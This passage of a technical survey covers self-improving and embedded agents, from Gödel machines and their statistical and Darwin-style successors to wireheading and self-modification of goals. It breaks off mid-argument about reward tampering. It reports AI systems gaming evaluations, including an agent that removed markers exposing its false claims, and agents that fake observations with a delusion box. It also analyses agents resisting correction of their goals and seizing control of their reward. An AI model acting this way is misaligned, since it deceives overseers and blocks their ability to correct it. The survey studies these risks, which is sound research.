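Philosophers dispute which agent is right. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news, while causal decision theory counts only what the action causes, which doesn't include the copy's choice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adopts the evidential view, partly because it allows new ways to cooperate and partly because current AI models that predict actions and observations together also estimate conditional probabilities. Ortega's rule takes the causal view.

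The preference for short programs strengthens this effect. A universe with two copies of one agent takes less code to describe than a universe with two unrelated agents, so it gets more weight from the start.

The simplest agent in this framework uses the one-step rule of Self-AIXI. Others plan $k$ steps ahead and rely on their self-prediction after that. As the self-model learns to predict the results of $k$-step planning, planning another $k$ steps on top of it amounts to planning $2k$ steps, and so on. Under further assumptions, such an agent approaches unlimited planning.

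If the mixture has a grain of truth, its predictions of actions and percepts converge to the correct ones. Several such agents then come to play approximately best replies to their beliefs, including beliefs about how similar they are to each other. Copies of an agent can cooperate in this kind of equilibrium, but not in the standard Nash equilibrium of the same game. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* obtains the grain of truth either from reflective oracles or from a reflective universal inductor, a new kind of predictor for universes whose agents use the same predictor. The paper proves that such an inductor exists.

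All the agents have to share one oracle, an idealisation that is hard to remove. Wyeth and colleagues see little justification for assuming this of independent people or machines. They find it more reasonable for a single agent that models itself, and speculate that it might also suit members of a common culture.

### A world that is always bigger than the agent

In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* had already defined value and intelligence for an agent that is part of its environment, instead of one that exchanges signals with it from outside. Lewandowski and colleagues write in *The World Is Bigger!* that this line of work did not consider how an agent learns when its capacity is limited.

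That limit is central to the big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Sutton put forward in 2024. The hypothesis is that the world is much bigger than the agent, so the agent may be unable to store the best policy and should keep adapting instead. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer can often make the agent larger than its environment, and in AIXI's case both are unlimited. But an agent that is part of its world is always smaller than that world, however large the designer makes it.

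Lewandowski and colleagues made this precise with worlds such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its eight neighbours. The Game of Life can carry out any computation, so in principle it can contain an agent, as a pattern in a finite group of cells. An agent whose memory takes up ten cells has at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ internal states. If its input never changed, it would return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and repeat itself from then on. A larger agent can do more, but there are always sequences of behaviour it can't produce.

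Lewandowski and colleagues also proved that an agent that maximises interactivity in such a world is suboptimal if it stops learning. Interactivity is their measure of how much an agent's future behaviour depends on continued learning. The proof doesn't cover every goal. For example, an agent that has found the better of the two levers loses nothing if it stops learning.

In the experiments, the agent observed only its own actions, so it had only itself to predict. Deep networks with standard non-linear units failed to sustain interactivity, so even in this setting an agent could run out of things it was able to learn. Deep linear networks did sustain interactivity, and did better with more layers.

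The big world view also makes the grain of truth assumption harder to accept for real agents. A short program can describe the rules of the Game of Life, so a small agent could store the true hypothesis about such a world. Working out what that hypothesis predicts would be much harder, because the agent would have to simulate the whole world, including itself. Self-AIXI, AIQI and the reflective predictors avoid this problem only because their definitions put no limit on computation.

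## Rewriting one's own program: proof, evidence and their limits

Unlike AIXI and its variants, the Gödel machine runs on a computer of limited speed, so a long calculation can reduce its reward. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) let the machine replace even the part of its software that decides on replacements, provided that it first proves the change useful.

### How the machine decides

A Gödel machine starts with two programs that share its computing time. The solver interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning method, such as Q-learning, which estimates action-values from experience. The proof searcher looks for changes to the software and for proofs that they are worth making.

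The machine's goal is usually the expected sum of rewards from the present step $t$ to the end of its life at step $T$, without discounting:

$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau) \,\Big|\, s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the content of the machine's memory, which includes its software, $Env$ is the state of the environment, and $\mu$ is the probability distribution that governs the environment. The machine may not know $\mu$. To prove anything about this sum, it needs axioms, which describe:

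- how each hardware instruction changes the memory;
- which inputs count as reward, and what computation and actions cost;
- whatever the designer knows or assumes about the environment;
- the initial software, including the proof searcher;
- the utility function $u$;
- the ordinary rules of arithmetic, probability and text handling.

A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as some programs print their own code. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) argues that complete self-modification requires such a description, and finds no evidence that current language models have one.

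The searcher runs many small programs, called proof techniques, which write proofs. In phase $i$ of the search, a technique $w$ with prior probability $P(w)$ may run for $2^i P(w)$ steps. A technique that has a probability of 1/1,024 and needs 1,000 steps therefore finishes in phase 20, when its allowance reaches 1,024 steps. The phases through phase 20 take at most about two million steps in total, not counting the work of clearing the memory between attempts. The search is slower than the best technique by no more than a constant factor, but that factor can be enormous. The machine can later replace the searcher if it proves that a faster one would be worthwhile.

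A proof technique can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference, or record part of the machine's current memory as a fact. It has no instruction for inserting an invalid step. It can also write a candidate program that would carry out the rewrite. The machine runs this program once it has proved a *target theorem* of the form

$$u[\text{switch at time } t_1] > u[\text{do not switch at time } t_1]$$

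The time $t_1$ lies slightly in the future because checking the proof also takes time.

### A switch over 1,000 steps

Suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left and its solver earns a reward of 0.5 per step. The searcher has found a program that earns 0.6 per step, but installing it takes 10 steps without reward.

| Plan | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the 0.5 program | 1,000 × 0.5 | 500 |
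| Switch to the 0.6 program | 990 × 0.6 | 594 |
| Wait for a 0.7 program, found at step 200 | 200 × 0.5 + 790 × 0.7 | 653 |
| Switch now, keep searching, switch again at step 200 | 190 × 0.6 + 790 × 0.7 | 667 |

If the searcher would find nothing else, switching is worth 594 and staying is worth 500, so the target theorem is true. The theorem would be false near the end of the machine's lifetime, because switching is worth more than staying only if more than 60 steps remain.

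Now suppose the searcher would find a 0.7 program at step 200. Not switching is then worth 653, because the search continues. A rewrite that installed the 0.6 program and deleted the searcher would still be worth only 594, so the machine could not prove it useful. A rewrite that installs the 0.6 program but keeps the searcher is worth 667, and the machine can make it at once. Each step of delay in finding the 0.7 program reduces that value by 0.1, so switching now remains better even if it slows the search, provided the delay is less than 140 steps.

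The machine only has to prove which of these totals is larger, not calculate them. Schmidhuber imagines a machine that finds its fridge empty at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. It may be able to prove that it should leave now and work out the details of the route later. A machine with a hundred-year life might prove that it should spend ten years building faster hardware. A machine whose reward all comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible may delete its own proof searcher.

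### What the optimality theorem assumes

Schmidhuber proved in his global optimality theorem that any rewrite the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The option of not switching includes every rewrite the present searcher might find later, so the target theorem compares the candidate with all of them. By the same reasoning, a proof about one rewrite also accounts for the later rewrites that rewrite makes possible, so the machine needs no separate level of software to supervise its improvements.

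A "globally optimal" rewrite is compared only with what the present searcher would go on to do, not with every program. If the searcher never proves a target theorem, the machine never replaces its initial solver, however bad that solver is.

The theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning they never prove both a statement and its opposite. For the rewrite to be useful in reality, what the axioms prove about utility must also be true. To see the difference, suppose the machine with two levers is pulling L, has 1,000 steps left and needs 10 to switch.

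- If its axioms give world A a probability of 1/3, trying R once and then keeping the better lever has an expected total of about 660. Staying with L gives 500, so the machine can prove that it should switch.
- If its axioms say only that the world is A or B, it can't prove this. The new plan would earn 990 in A but 494.5 in B, slightly less than 500.
- If its axioms wrongly say that the world is A, it can prove that it should pull R forever. In world B it would then earn nothing.

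All three sets of axioms can be consistent. AIXI gets its probabilities from the universal prior, whereas a Gödel machine depends on what its designer wrote into the axioms. Better theorem-proving software would find more proofs but would not make false axioms true.

### Useful changes that the machine cannot prove useful

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms that covers arithmetic and can be listed by a program leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine therefore has to ignore some useful rewrites whose value it cannot prove. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, humans cannot do much either. But engineers often adopt a change because it did well in tests, without proof that it will keep doing well.

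Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, show that a machine that relies on proof can miss infinitely many improvements. They give a program a score of 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A program $q$ that outputs 1 immediately is then an improvement on another program $p$ exactly when $p$ never outputs 1.

The machine cannot prove every such improvement. If it could, we could find out whether any given $p$ ever outputs 1 by running $p$ and searching for the proof at the same time, since one of the two would have to succeed. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows that no program can settle this question for every $p$. Adding a few of the unprovable improvements as axioms would still leave infinitely many without a proof.

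### Trusting a successor that uses the same axioms

A rewrite may leave a proof searcher in place that will make further rewrites. To rely on it, the machine would need to know that whatever the searcher proves is true. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 stands in the way. Let $T$ be a consistent system of axioms that includes enough arithmetic, and let $\Box P$ mean "$T$ proves $P$". Löb showed that

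$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } P$$

The system $T$ can therefore prove "if $P$ is provable in $T$, then $P$" only if it can already prove $P$. When $P$ is "0 = 1", this implication means that $T$ is consistent, and Gödel had already shown that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

In the 1,000-step example, the machine must establish that the program its searcher adopts at step 200 will be good. If it could predict which program that will be, it could reason about the program directly. Usually it can't, because the next 200 steps are needed to find the program. It must then infer that the program will be useful from the fact that the searcher will have proved it useful, and its own axioms cannot justify that inference in general.

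Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. An agent can sometimes trust a successor with weaker axioms, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor could only trust a still weaker one, so the axioms would weaken with each rewrite until their strength was used up.

Schmidhuber addresses the worry about destructive later changes by having the machine make a change only if it is useful for all the later changes it affects. Löb's theorem doesn't contradict this, but the theorem makes it harder to prove that a change meets this condition. The problem may be smaller when the old and new programs keep the same searcher, because doubts about the searcher then apply to both, and it matters most when the rewrite replaces the searcher. Moser and colleagues point to research on "tiling agents" and "Vingean reflection",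 which studies when an agent can trust its successors without becoming inconsistent or refusing too many changes.

### An error budget instead of a proof

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test. The system limits the probability that it ever adopts a candidate that is not an improvement.

1. The system proposes a change and may screen it on development data.
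2. It freezes the candidate, the current version and the rules of the test.
3. It reserves part of a fixed error budget for this test.
4. It compares the two versions on fresh data, and adopts the candidate only if the evidence meets the reserved error level.

Suppose the total error probability allowed is $\delta = 0.05$, and test number $k$ is allotted $\delta/(k(k+1))$ of it. The first test may have an error probability of 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the third 0.0042. These probabilities never add up to more than 0.05, so the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is at most 5 per cent. Later proposals may depend on earlier results, as long as each test remains valid once its candidate is fixed.

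This guarantee is weaker than Schmidhuber's. It covers only the score on a chosen measure, not the machine's whole future, and it doesn't ensure that any improvement will occur. The system must also be unable to change the test, the access to test data or the record of the budget. Part of the software must therefore be protected from self-modification.

Evidence can also be expensive. Suppose that scores lie between 0 and 1, the true gain is $\mu$, the error level is $\alpha$, and the system should detect the gain with probability $1-\beta$. A simple test achieves this if the number of paired comparisons $n$ satisfies

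$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

Detecting a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 with 90 per cent probability therefore takes about 2,400 comparisons in the first test and 3,700 in the tenth. Better tests may need fewer, but a machine with a lifetime of 1,000 steps could not complete this one. Schmidhuber similarly argued for proof on the grounds that fully testing one behaviour can take a reinforcement learner's entire lifetime.

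Wu and colleagues tried the method on a program that repeatedly adjusted its settings for a set of numerical calculations. When the program adopted every change that passed a quick screening, it accepted at least one non-improvement in 76.5 per cent of 2,000 runs. With the error budget this never happened, and final success rose from 75.8 to 77.7 per cent, but the program needed about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary 5 per cent test for each change did equally well with slightly fewer comparisons, so the experiment supports careful testing more than a shared budget.

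In simulated runs with weaker effects, the budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3–4 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. However, almost all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that had no effect, and the system ended with a lower score because it also rejected useful changes.

Wu and colleagues also trained an image classifier. The first candidate used a lower learning rate. In 25,000 paired comparisons, only the candidate was right 3,941 times and only its parent was right 954 times, so the system adopted the candidate. The next candidate looked 0.43 percentage points better on development data, but on fresh data it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the system kept the current version. Wu and colleagues treat their earlier, longer training runs as exploratory because the records do not show that the tests were valid.

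A fixed budget can also end improvement. If there is a limit to how decisive the evidence from any one attempt can be, the expected number of changes the system accepts is finite, even if it runs forever.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) drops both the proof and the guarantee. Its coding agents edit their own code and then take a programming test. Each agent is a language model with a scaffold written in Python. It starts with only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.

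The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats the following cycle:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. High scorers are more likely to be chosen, and so are agents with few children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
3. It writes this feature into a copy of its code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks, and promising agents go on to larger sets.
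5. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The child doesn't have to score higher than its parent, a major difference from the Gödel machine, which never makes a change without proof that it helps. Two of the best agent's ancestors did worse than their own parents, so a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have ended this lineage before it produced the best agent.

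After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had learned to view and edit parts of a file, make several attempts at a problem and choose between the results.

Two comparisons help explain these gains. When the original agent wrote every modification, progress soon slowed, which suggests that the improved agents had also become better at making improvements. When the system kept only the latest working agent, one bad change made further progress harder.

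The new scaffold also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the model used during the search, the first agent solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. An agent evolved only on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score there.

The agents changed only the code around a language model whose weights stayed fixed. They could not alter the benchmark, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future versions could rewrite their own training scripts.

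### What the successors report

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the developers' own summary, infers from the higher coding scores that the system also got better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this assumption and found that an agent's benchmark score is only a weak guide to how good its descendants will be. Their system therefore judges a parent by the combined results of its whole line:

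$$\text{estimated promise} = \frac{\text{tasks passed by the agent and its descendants}}{\text{tasks attempted by the agent and its descendants}}$$

For example, suppose agent X passes 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants pass 10 of 40, while agent Y passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 26 of 40. Pooling each agent's results with those of its descendants gives estimates of 0.32 for X and 0.60 for Y, so the system is more likely to extend Y's line even though X itself scored higher.

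Wang and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, proved that a perfect version of this measure would be enough to reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions. The proof makes strong assumptions: only the final agent's score counts, the system can repeat any test, proofs use no resources, and every modification uses the same amount. The result does not apply to the original Gödel machine, which has only one run and uses up resources as it reasons.

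The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 of 60 SWE-bench tasks (56.7 per cent), while the better of two earlier systems solved 32 (53.3 per cent). The new system also used less than half the computing time. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent later matched the best officially checked human-designed agent on another version of the benchmark.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the evidence an agent sees before it edits itself. Earlier systems usually showed the agent one failed attempt. This one can also show it several of its own attempts, or another agent's attempt at the same task. With the same number of tests and edits, the Huxley method raised a Polyglot score from 50.8 to 77.9 per cent, and the Mendel method to 93.2 per cent.

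Liu and colleagues then tried both Polyglot agents on tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The starting agent solved 16.7 per cent of them, the Huxley agent 13.3 and the Mendel agent 26.7. The Huxley agent had gained 27 points on the test that guided its changes but lost about 3 on SWE-bench Pro. Liu and colleagues ran few independent repetitions, so the exact differences are uncertain.

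A better frozen language model may well improve an agent more than many rounds of changes to the code around it. With the newer model that Liu and colleagues used, the starting agent solved 68.3 per cent of their SWE-bench tasks, more than the Darwin Gödel Machine had reached after 80 rounds, though the task sets differ.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) made one more layer editable. One part of the system rewrites the scaffold, and another rewrites the strategy for rewriting it, but the program that runs this outer layer stays fixed. Scores rose by 15 to 39 points on four text-based games, but not on a version of NetHack that was too hard for the frozen model. Zhou also cites evaluations in which evolved scaffolds did no better than giving the original agent more computation at test time.

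Other systems differ in which parts can change. Ren and colleagues describe Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while working on a problem. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the evaluators evolve along with the agents. The table compares the systems that have more detailed results.

| System | What it can rewrite | What decides | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All its software | A proof from its axioms | The hardware's rules |
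| Statistical Gödel Machine | A model, training procedure or task code | A test on fresh data | The test and the error budget |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's scaffold | A coding benchmark | The model, benchmark and archive rules |
| Huxley and Mendel Gödel Machines | An agent's scaffold | Benchmark results across the archive | The model, benchmark and search rules |
| Hierarchical Self-Improvement | A scaffold and the strategy for rewriting it | Game scores | The model, scoring and outermost program |

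Only the Gödel machine can rewrite its whole program, and nobody has built a full version of it. The other systems are named after it but modify themselves in more limited ways.

### No test accepts exactly the real improvements

An ideal test would accept every real improvement and nothing else. Moser and colleagues prove that no program that always gives an answer can do this for all possible changes, even with unlimited computing time.

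They use the score from before: 1 for a program that stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Let $p$ be a current program that outputs 0, and let $V$ be the test. Now construct a candidate $q$ that runs $V$ on the proposal to replace $p$ with $q$:

$$q \text{ outputs } \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } V \text{ accepts } q \\ 1 & \text{if } V \text{ rejects } q \end{cases}$$

If $V$ accepts $q$, then $q$ scores 0 and is no improvement. If $V$ rejects $q$, then $q$ scores 1 and $V$ has missed an improvement. A theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. The same argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour and ranks at least one possible behaviour above another.

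The problem remains even if the system only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals and may read the code that produces the list. The list can contain copies of $p$ and a single candidate that outputs 0 if the system chooses it and 1 otherwise. The system then either picks a non-improvement or misses the only improvement in the list.

Letting the test make random choices doesn't solve the problem either. If a test always stops and is right at least two-thirds of the time on every proposal, an ordinary program could work through all the test's possible coin tosses and take the majority answer. That program would be a perfect test, which cannot exist. Keeping the test secret makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists. The theorem doesn't cover a test that consults a human, because such a test isn't fully automatic.

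This result is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that self-improvement is impossible or that a given test makes many mistakes. A test can avoid accepting any bad change by rejecting everything, or avoid missing any good one by accepting everything. Useful tests fall between these extremes. Programmers can also verify many particular programs, even though no method works for all of them.

The candidate in the proof is artificial, because it behaves badly exactly when the test accepts it. A more ordinary danger is a system that learns what its evaluator rewards and produces changes that look good to the evaluator. Moser and colleagues see their theorem as a formal counterpart of this behaviour. The theorem doesn't establish how often the behaviour occurs, so that has to be measured in experiments.

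### What self-revision cannot add

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, asks whether an agent can solve new kinds of problem by rewriting itself. Suppose the agent starts with a fixed source of information $A$, such as a database, and computes each revision using only $A$. A single program with access to $A$ could then simulate the whole process, including every change to how the agent improves itself. If the process always ends with a correct answer, that program solves the same problem.

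Self-revision therefore cannot give an agent a general solution to the halting problem for programs that use $A$. This does not limit practical progress, because the theory ignores speed. An agent could store answers it had calculated slowly, and so answer more and more questions quickly, without ever solving a previously uncomputable problem.

Lu also studies when an agent can stop consulting a teacher. Suppose the teacher answers yes or no about whole numbers, using an unknown rule that depends on the last three binary digits. For 3, 5 and 6, the rules "the last two digits differ" and "the third digit from the right is 1" both give the answers no, yes and yes. They disagree about 1, so an agent that matched the teacher on all three numbers could still have learned the wrong rule.

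If the agent knows enough about the possible rules, it can choose questions that distinguish them and then prove that it needs no more help. In this example, three such questions are enough. But Lu proves that no general procedure can extract this knowledge from arbitrary programs, even when there are only two candidates.

Lu tested an agent that could rewrite the program that chose its questions to a teacher, and measured the share of all inputs that the teacher's replies had settled, averaged over the period of questioning. When the common inputs changed, the self-revising program settled 50 per cent on average, and a frozen one settled 9 per cent. A simple rule that always chose the most informative question for the current sample reached 53 per cent in about a tenth of the time. Before the change, the agent had accepted edits that raised its score on the samples but left the true share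 unchanged.

### When the measured score rises and the true score falls

Practical tests have time limits, which make a guarantee possible again. Moser and colleagues let the system examine a fixed number of proposals and run each one for at most $T$ steps, so it can try them all. It always finishes, accepts only changes that raise the time-limited score, and finds such a change if the proposals contain one. The artificial candidate $q$ is no longer a problem, because it would have to run the entire test within its own time limit.

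The guarantee covers only the time-limited score. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but takes slightly longer than the limit on each, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Five updates follow, each of which makes it solve one more task within the limit and give up on another. Its measured score has then risen to 5, while its true score has fallen to 5.

| Updates accepted | Tasks solved in time | Tasks solved slowly | Measured score | True score |
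|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Every update passes the test and makes the program worse. This can happen even if no program refers to itself or tries to game the test. An error budget would not prevent it, because each update really improves the measured score.

This result is more relevant to ordinary systems than the impossibility theorem, because ordinary systems all work with limited tests. The Huxley agent that improved on Polyglot and got worse on SWE-bench Pro fits the pattern, though the samples were small. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a milder case. Its best agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search but 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark, still far above the starting score.

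A clearer failure came when the Darwin Gödel Machine was used to reduce false claims by its agents, such as saying they had run tests when they had not. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the system sometimes removed the markers that revealed such claims. This lowered the measured number of false claims without solving the problem.

Moser and colleagues recommend a short test for each update and a periodic evaluation with a larger budget. In the ten-task example, a longer time limit would reveal the slow solutions and show that the updates had done harm. This works if the larger test measures what the smaller one missed. It is still an open question how fast the true score can fall when a system adapts to the schedule of these checks.

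## Changing one's own goal or reward signal

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could edit their own code but not the benchmark that scored them. An agent that can reach the source of its score has another way to raise it. It could change any of three things:

- **Its goal.** The agent replaces the utility function by which it judges the future, perhaps with one that gives every history the value 1.
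- **Its reward signal.** The agent still maximises reward, but it interferes with the number that arrives, so that every percept contains a reward of 1.
- **Its observations.** The agent changes what its sensors report, so that it appears to have reached its goal when it has not.

Researchers call interference with rewards or observations wireheading. Unlike a change of goal, it leaves the agent's own program as it was.

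### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) gives several agents related to AIXI an imaginary device called a delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box, which uses the program to turn the world's observation into the one the agent receives. The initial program passes everything through unchanged.

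The reward-seeking agent programs the box to replace every reward with 1. Suppose it gives probability $P$ to the existence of the box, and expects a reward of 0.5 per step if the box exists but is not used. Using the box then gives an expected reward of at least $P$ per step. Not using it gives at most $0.5P + (1-P)$, even if a world without a box would always give 1. The agent therefore uses the box once $P$ exceeds 2/3. If it expects $\bar r$ instead of 0.5 when the box exists but is not used, the threshold is $1/(2-\bar r)$. This threshold is an upper limit. If a world without a box would also give 0.5, the agent uses the box once $P$ exceeds 1/2.

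A goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that value. Suppose reaching the goal takes 10 steps, while faking the observations takes 3 and works with probability $P$. Reaching the goal is then worth 1/1,024 and faking it is worth $P/8$, so the agent will fake it if $P$ is above 1/128.

A prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 for each observation it predicts correctly. It can program the box to show only zeros and then predict every observation correctly.

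Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to leave the box alone. It aims to rule out as many possible environments as it can. Because it wrote the box's program, it learns nothing new from the output, but it may still learn something from the world outside. Ring and Orseau conclude that this kind of agent may be the most suitable for an AGI.

That recommendation has limits. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the result holds only if the box cannot produce random observations. A box that tossed coins would attract the agent just as the noisy lever N did. The book adds that knowledge-seeking agents have very specialised utility functions, so they are little help when someone wants a particular job done. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) also notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs, despite their formal style. For example, they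 assume that the agent has explored enough to consider the box likely, but AIXI might stop exploring before then.

The agents so far risk nothing by using the box. Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so the agent can in effect die. In one special case, the environment can replace the reward-seeking agent with a "simpleton" that always sets the box to give a reward of 0. The reward is 1 at every step while the original agent survives, and 0 once the simpleton has replaced it.

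The reward is then 1 exactly when the agent's code is intact, so the best policy for collecting reward is also the best policy for an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. The reward-seeking agent can still notice danger, because it can falsify the reward and leave the rest of each observation unchanged. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents face a harder choice, since they have to replace the observations that might warn them of a threat. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state by hiding, removing threats or negotiating.

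### Three ways to score a change of goal

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still pursues them. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) tested this argument in general reinforcement learning. In the paper's model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will use from the next step on.

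All three of their agents maximise a discounted sum of utilities:

$$Q(h_{<t}, a_t) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u(h_{1:k})\right]$$

They differ in which utility function $u$ scores a future step $k$ and in which policy the agent expects to follow at that step.

- A **hedonistic** agent scores step $k$ with $u_{k+1}$, the utility function it will have just after that step.
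- An **ignorant** agent scores every step with its present function $u_t$, and expects to keep following its present policy whatever modifications it makes.
- A **realistic** agent also scores every step with $u_t$, but expects to follow $\pi_k$, the policy that its modifications will have put in place by then.

Suppose the agent knows it is in world B, where lever L yields 0.5 and lever R yields nothing. Its current utility is the amount it receives. While pulling L, it can switch to a utility function that assigns 1 to every history. All levers then look equally good to it, and we assume its tie-breaking rule picks R.

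The hedonistic agent gives the switch a value of 1 because the new function scores this step and every later one. The ignorant agent expects to keep pulling L after the switch, so it calculates $0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. The realistic agent predicts that it will pull R, so it calculates $0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.05$.

| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of switching | What it does |
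|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.5 | 1 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.5 | 0.05 | Keeps its goal |

An agent that switches gets 0.05 by the original standard, whatever it calculated beforehand. Everitt and colleagues proved a general theorem for each row. For a hedonistic agent, always choosing the function that returns 1 is an optimal policy. For an ignorant agent, a modification does not affect the value of a plan, so the agent may damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that runs into a rock and breaks its computer. AIXI comes closest to this type, because it assumes that it is outside the world and that its actions cannot affect its own program.

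A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy may still modify itself, but every later policy it adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. If the tie-breaking rule had picked L, the switch would have been worth 0.5 and the agent could have made it without changing its behaviour. The designer therefore doesn't have to punish self-modification, and a penalty might also rule out useful changes such as faster code.

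Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that a realistic agent performs well according to its original utility function, since it maximises that function. The theorem also shows that no optimal policy leads to a harmful modification, whereas an earlier result by Hibbard showed only that some optimal policy makes no modifications. The theorem covers the histories that the agent actually produces, and it assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, which a real system would have to learn.

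### What goal preservation costs, and what it leaves open

Preserving a goal is desirable only if the goal is right. Suppose the designers meant to reward pulls of R but wrote a utility function that rewards pulls of L. If they try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist, because it expects to pull R after the correction and that scores 0 under the faulty function. The same agent may also interfere with a plan to teach it better values over time, because a future self that has stopped learning new values scores higher under its present utility function.

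Self-modification can also remove exploration. Suppose the agent's program contains a rule that will make it try R once, but the agent gives world A a probability of only 1/17, too low for the test to be worthwhile by its own beliefs. The realistic agent therefore deletes the rule and never learns whether it is in world A. The guarantees for Thompson sampling and AIQI depend on this kind of exploration, so they would no longer hold if those agents could rewrite themselves and judged the rewrite by expected return.

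Goal preservation doesn't prevent wireheading either. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess agent that is rewarded for winning. A realistic agent won't use a bug to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, because it would then stop trying to win. But their theorem doesn't cover an agent that alters the chess program to report a win, because doing so fully satisfies its original utility function, "maximise the reward received".

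In the lever example, suppose that interfering with the signal takes one step without reward and then gives 1 forever. For a realistic reward maximiser in world B, this has a value of 0.9, against 0.5 for pulling L. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine would be vulnerable to the delusion box for the same reason. Its axioms define success by the reward that arrives at its inputs, so it could correctly prove that the box is useful.

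A utility function can avoid this particular problem by referring to the agent's actions. If the function gives 0.5 for each pull of L, the agent gains nothing from a false reward. But this works only because the designer already knows which lever is better, and using a reward was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* notes that Hutter had discussed agents that corrupt the source of their rewards, and proposes a remedy in which the agent learns a model of its own calculations of future value.

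### The argument that a reward learner would take control of its reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that an advanced wireheading agent would intervene in how people provide its reward, rather than sit idle and harmlessly collect false rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* relies on their work for the view that AIXI would arguably seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it.

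If an operator in world B watches the levers and sends the agent its reward through a cable, the conclusion of such an argument depends on six premises.

1. **The agent chooses its actions by the future reward it expects**, using a model of the world that it has learned. AIXI does this by definition.
2. **It considers the possibility that reward depends on the cable.** In one hypothesis, the reward follows the operator's judgement whatever happens to the cable. In another, it follows whatever number the cable carries. As long as nobody interferes, both predict the same percepts, so no amount of ordinary experience can decide between them.
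3. **It finds the possibility worth testing.** If interference works, it gives 1 at every step. If it fails, the agent loses one step's reward and goes back to L. These are the same payoffs as for trying lever R, so the agent makes the test if it gives the cable hypothesis a probability above 1/11.
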